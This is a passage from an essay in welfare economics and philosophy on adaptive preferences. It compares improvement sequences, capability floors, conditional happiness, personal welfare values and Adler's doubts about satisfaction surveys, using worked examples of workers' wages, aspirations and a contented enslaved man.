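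An improvement sequence is a series of changes, each of which the person prefers by the preferences she has at the time. In Elster's example, a person always prefers whichever of London and Paris she isn't living in. She could move back and forth for ever, improving her situation each time by her preferences at that moment, yet make no overall progress. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls preferences like hers "anti-adaptive".

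With only two situations, adaptive preferences rule out such a circle. If she prefers B while living in A, she still prefers B once she is there, so going back to A is not an improvement. With three situations, this isn't enough. Consider someone with these preferences:

| Where she lives | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

Her preferences are adaptive by the definition, but she will willingly move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Von Weizsäcker excludes cases like this with further assumptions. Preferences must be continuous, so that tiny changes in what people have do not reverse them. People must always prefer more of every good. A regularity condition also limits how indifference curves from different preferences can cross. Given these assumptions, he proves that if preferences are adaptive, no improvement sequence can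 return to its starting point.

The full proof is long, but he offers a short one for cases where we can put numbers on how much people get out of a situation. It assumes that a person gets the most out of a situation when she has the preferences formed by living in it. Suppose she gets 5 from A while living there. Moving to B gives her 6 at first and 7 once she has adapted, and moving on to C gives her 8 at first and 9 once she has adapted again. A return to A would be an improvement only if it gave her more than 9, but A can never give her more than 5.

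This result lets economists call one situation better than another when a person can move from the second to the first by steps she welcomes at the time. They can then rank situations consistently and keep using cost-benefit analysis, even though preferences change along the way. Von Weizsäcker (2024), in *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*, presents this as a way to keep judging economies by individuals' own preferences without assuming that those preferences are fixed.

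The ranking does not count reshaped wants as an improvement. A raise from 4 to 5 is a step up for the worker, but a fall in his aspiration alone is not, because he still has what he had before. If his employer cuts his wage to 3, the cut does not become an improvement when he gets used to it, because he preferred 4 when it happened.

However, the ranking starts from people's current preferences. If the contented enslaved man would refuse freedom, freeing him is an improvement by this standard only if a series of smaller changes that he welcomes, such as learning to read, leads him there. He has a claim to be free whether or not such a path exists.

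Von Weizsäcker also draws some conclusions that give more weight to approval after the fact. He welcomes entrepreneurs who introduce products that most people would have rejected in advance but are glad of later. That is mostly harmless when people can decline to buy the product, but the same reasoning would be dangerous if it let an employer impose a new pay system and wait for his workers to accept it. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), von Weizsäcker argues that institutions need adaptive preferences to be stable and legitimate. He may be right about stability, but slavery in North America lasted for more than two centuries, and if some enslaved people got used to it, that did not make it legitimate.

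### Capabilities first, satisfaction afterwards

Capability theorists could let the official pursue satisfaction only after everyone has reached a minimum, for example a threshold for each item on Nussbaum's list. In Goodin's terms, this is a filter on what comes out of the decision. It doesn't require anyone to decide which of a person's wants are authentic, and it doesn't let contentment make up for hunger.

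Suppose a worker needs a wage of at least 5 to buy decent food and a visit to a doctor, and the official has a budget of 40 for the five workers. As before, raising one worker's wage by one unit costs her 5, and lowering one worker's aspiration by one unit costs her 1. She first has to spend 5 × 5 = 25 to raise all five wages from 4 to 5. She can then use the remaining 15 to lower every aspiration from 8 to 5. All five workers now have the necessities and a satisfaction of 10, and their employers owe them a total of 15 instead of 20.

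The floor has forced her to do some good, since without it she could have bought the same five 10s for 20 and left wages alone. But above the floor she has the same incentive as before. She could set the floor at 8, but 8 is what these employers owe, not what a decent life costs. A surgeon whose hospital withholds half her salary may be far above any reasonable floor and still have a claim to the withheld half.

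A strict floor can also be too demanding. If one person is so ill that no treatment could bring him to the threshold for bodily health, the official might spend her whole budget on him and have nothing left to improve anyone else's happiness. Most people would accept some limit on what she must spend, but that limit needs its own justification.

### Conditions on happiness, and people's own values

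The philosopher Jan-Willem van der Rijt treats happiness as valuable only on certain conditions. Kant similarly wrote in 1785 that an impartial observer could take no pleasure in the unbroken prosperity of a person without a trace of good will. Kant's condition concerns the happy person's character. To deal with contented subjects, we would need a condition about how others treat them, such as that nobody is wronging them.

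With that condition, the worker's 10 counts for nothing until his employer pays him. The official can no longer gain by reshaping his wants, and she has a reason to get him paid. This is the only objective here that responds to the debt itself, but it does so because we wrote the debt into it. We still have to check the contract to know whether the condition holds.

The condition also seems too harsh if we apply it to happiness as a whole. An enslaved man may take real joy in his children, and it would be cruel to say that his joy has no value because somebody is wronging him. It seems better to say that his happiness is good for him but does nothing to justify his enslavement.

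Haybron and Tiberius (2015), in *Well-Being Policy*, want governments to avoid taking sides on what makes a life go well. They argue for "pragmatic subjectivism", the view that respect for persons requires a wellbeing policy to promote what its intended beneficiaries see as good for them, such as pleasure for a hedonist or excellence for a follower of Aristotle. Under this view, policy should follow a person's "personal welfare values", the values she sees as bearing on her own wellbeing, rather than her mere preferences.

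This helps when wants have adapted but values have not. The worker may have stopped wanting higher pay but still value his children's health and being able to see his friends. If more money would help with these, the policy favours more money, even if he never asks for it. To apply the idea, a government would have to ask people what they value and track those things, which is harder than asking them to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10.

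But deprivation can shape values as well as wants. The wife in Hill's example may sincerely see her husband's success as the best thing in her own life. A government that accepted her values as they are would respect her, but it would also preserve the effects of her upbringing on them, much as a system does when it freezes its user's initial preferences. A person's welfare values also don't determine what others owe her.

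The objectives give different answers in the test cases:

| Objective | Fox | Contented enslaved man | Woman who underfeeds herself | Disabled person who rates her life highly | Worker who aspires to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed preferences | Wants the grapes again if he learns they are sweet | May want freedom once he knows the facts | May still put herself last | Her view stands | Score falls to 6 if he learns the going rate and wants it |
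| Preferences without the effects of injustice | His view stands | His contentment counts for little | Her preference counts for less if the custom is unjust | Her view stands, unless unjust exclusion shaped it | Score falls, once we know the pay is unjust |
| Equivalent income | A loss only if he would give something up for the grapes | No loss of freedom if he would give up nothing for it | No loss if she would give up nothing to eat more | A loss equal to what she would give up to change her condition | His low pay shows, but not the debt |
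| Improvement sequences | Getting the grapes is a gain if he wants them | Freedom is a gain if he welcomes the steps towards it | More food is a gain if she welcomes it | A change is a gain if she welcomes it | A rise is a gain, a lower aspiration is not |
| Capability floor | Makes no difference | Far below the floor | Below the floor if she has no real chance to eat more | Depends on whether the list requires walking or mobility | Helps only if 4 is below the floor |
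| Happiness, if nobody is wronging the person | Counts | Does not count | Does not count if others are wronging her | Counts if she has the access that others owe her | Does not count until he gets his pay |
| Personal welfare values | Grapes matter if he thinks they do | Freedom matters if he values it | Her health matters if she values it | Her own values decide | Pay matters if it serves what he values |

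### Adler's doubts, and a case for the plain score

The legal scholar Matthew Adler doubts that governments should base policy on satisfaction surveys at all. In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* (2013), he distinguishes two things such surveys might measure. Preference utility is the extent to which a person has what she prefers, and experience utility is the quality of her mental states. The two can differ because people care about more than their own mental states. For example, the worker may want his daughter to do well after his death, though he will never experience it.

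He thinks the surveys are poor evidence of preference utility, partly because people have different preferences and use the scales differently. Among other things, he criticizes using survey data to value things that have no market price. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra £1,000 of income raises people's satisfaction by 0.02 points, and living in a damp home lowers it by 0.1. The estimated value of a dry home is then 0.1 ÷ 0.02 × £1,000 = £5,000. If the tenants get used to the damp and it lowers their satisfaction by only 0.04, the estimate falls to £2,000, even if they would still pay £5,000 to get rid of it.

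Adler argues that if we want to know about people's preferences, it is much better to ask about them directly. On experience utility, he points out that it is highly controversial whether wellbeing consists only in good experiences. He finds it more plausible that a measure of experiences indicates one aspect of wellbeing, but argues that even this kind of measure is hard to construct.

His criticism is strong against a government that measures everything that matters in points of satisfaction. But his preferred surveys would not solve the problem of redress either. They would detect the damp because the tenants still want dry homes, but would miss it if a tenant had stopped wanting one. They also would not show whether a landlord had a duty to fix the damp.

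There are also good reasons to keep asking people how satisfied they are. The question costs little to ask, and national statistical offices already ask it. The answers can reveal losses that nobody thought to list. In the German panel data, for example, unemployment hurt people much more than the poverty that came with it. Even critics such as Decancq and colleagues rely on satisfaction data to estimate the trade-offs behind equivalent income.

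A low score is usually more informative than a high one, because low expectations can produce a high score. If the worker reports a 3, something is probably wrong, though not necessarily an injustice. An inspectorate could therefore use low scores to decide which workplaces to inspect first, provided it also inspects some where everyone seems content.

Uncorrected scores also have an advantage over corrected ones, because every correction gives somebody the power to overrule what people say about their own lives. A ministry can dismiss its angriest citizens as misinformed if it counts only informed preferences, or as expecting too much if it adjusts for aspirations. If it also publishes the uncorrected answers, others can check what the correction removed.
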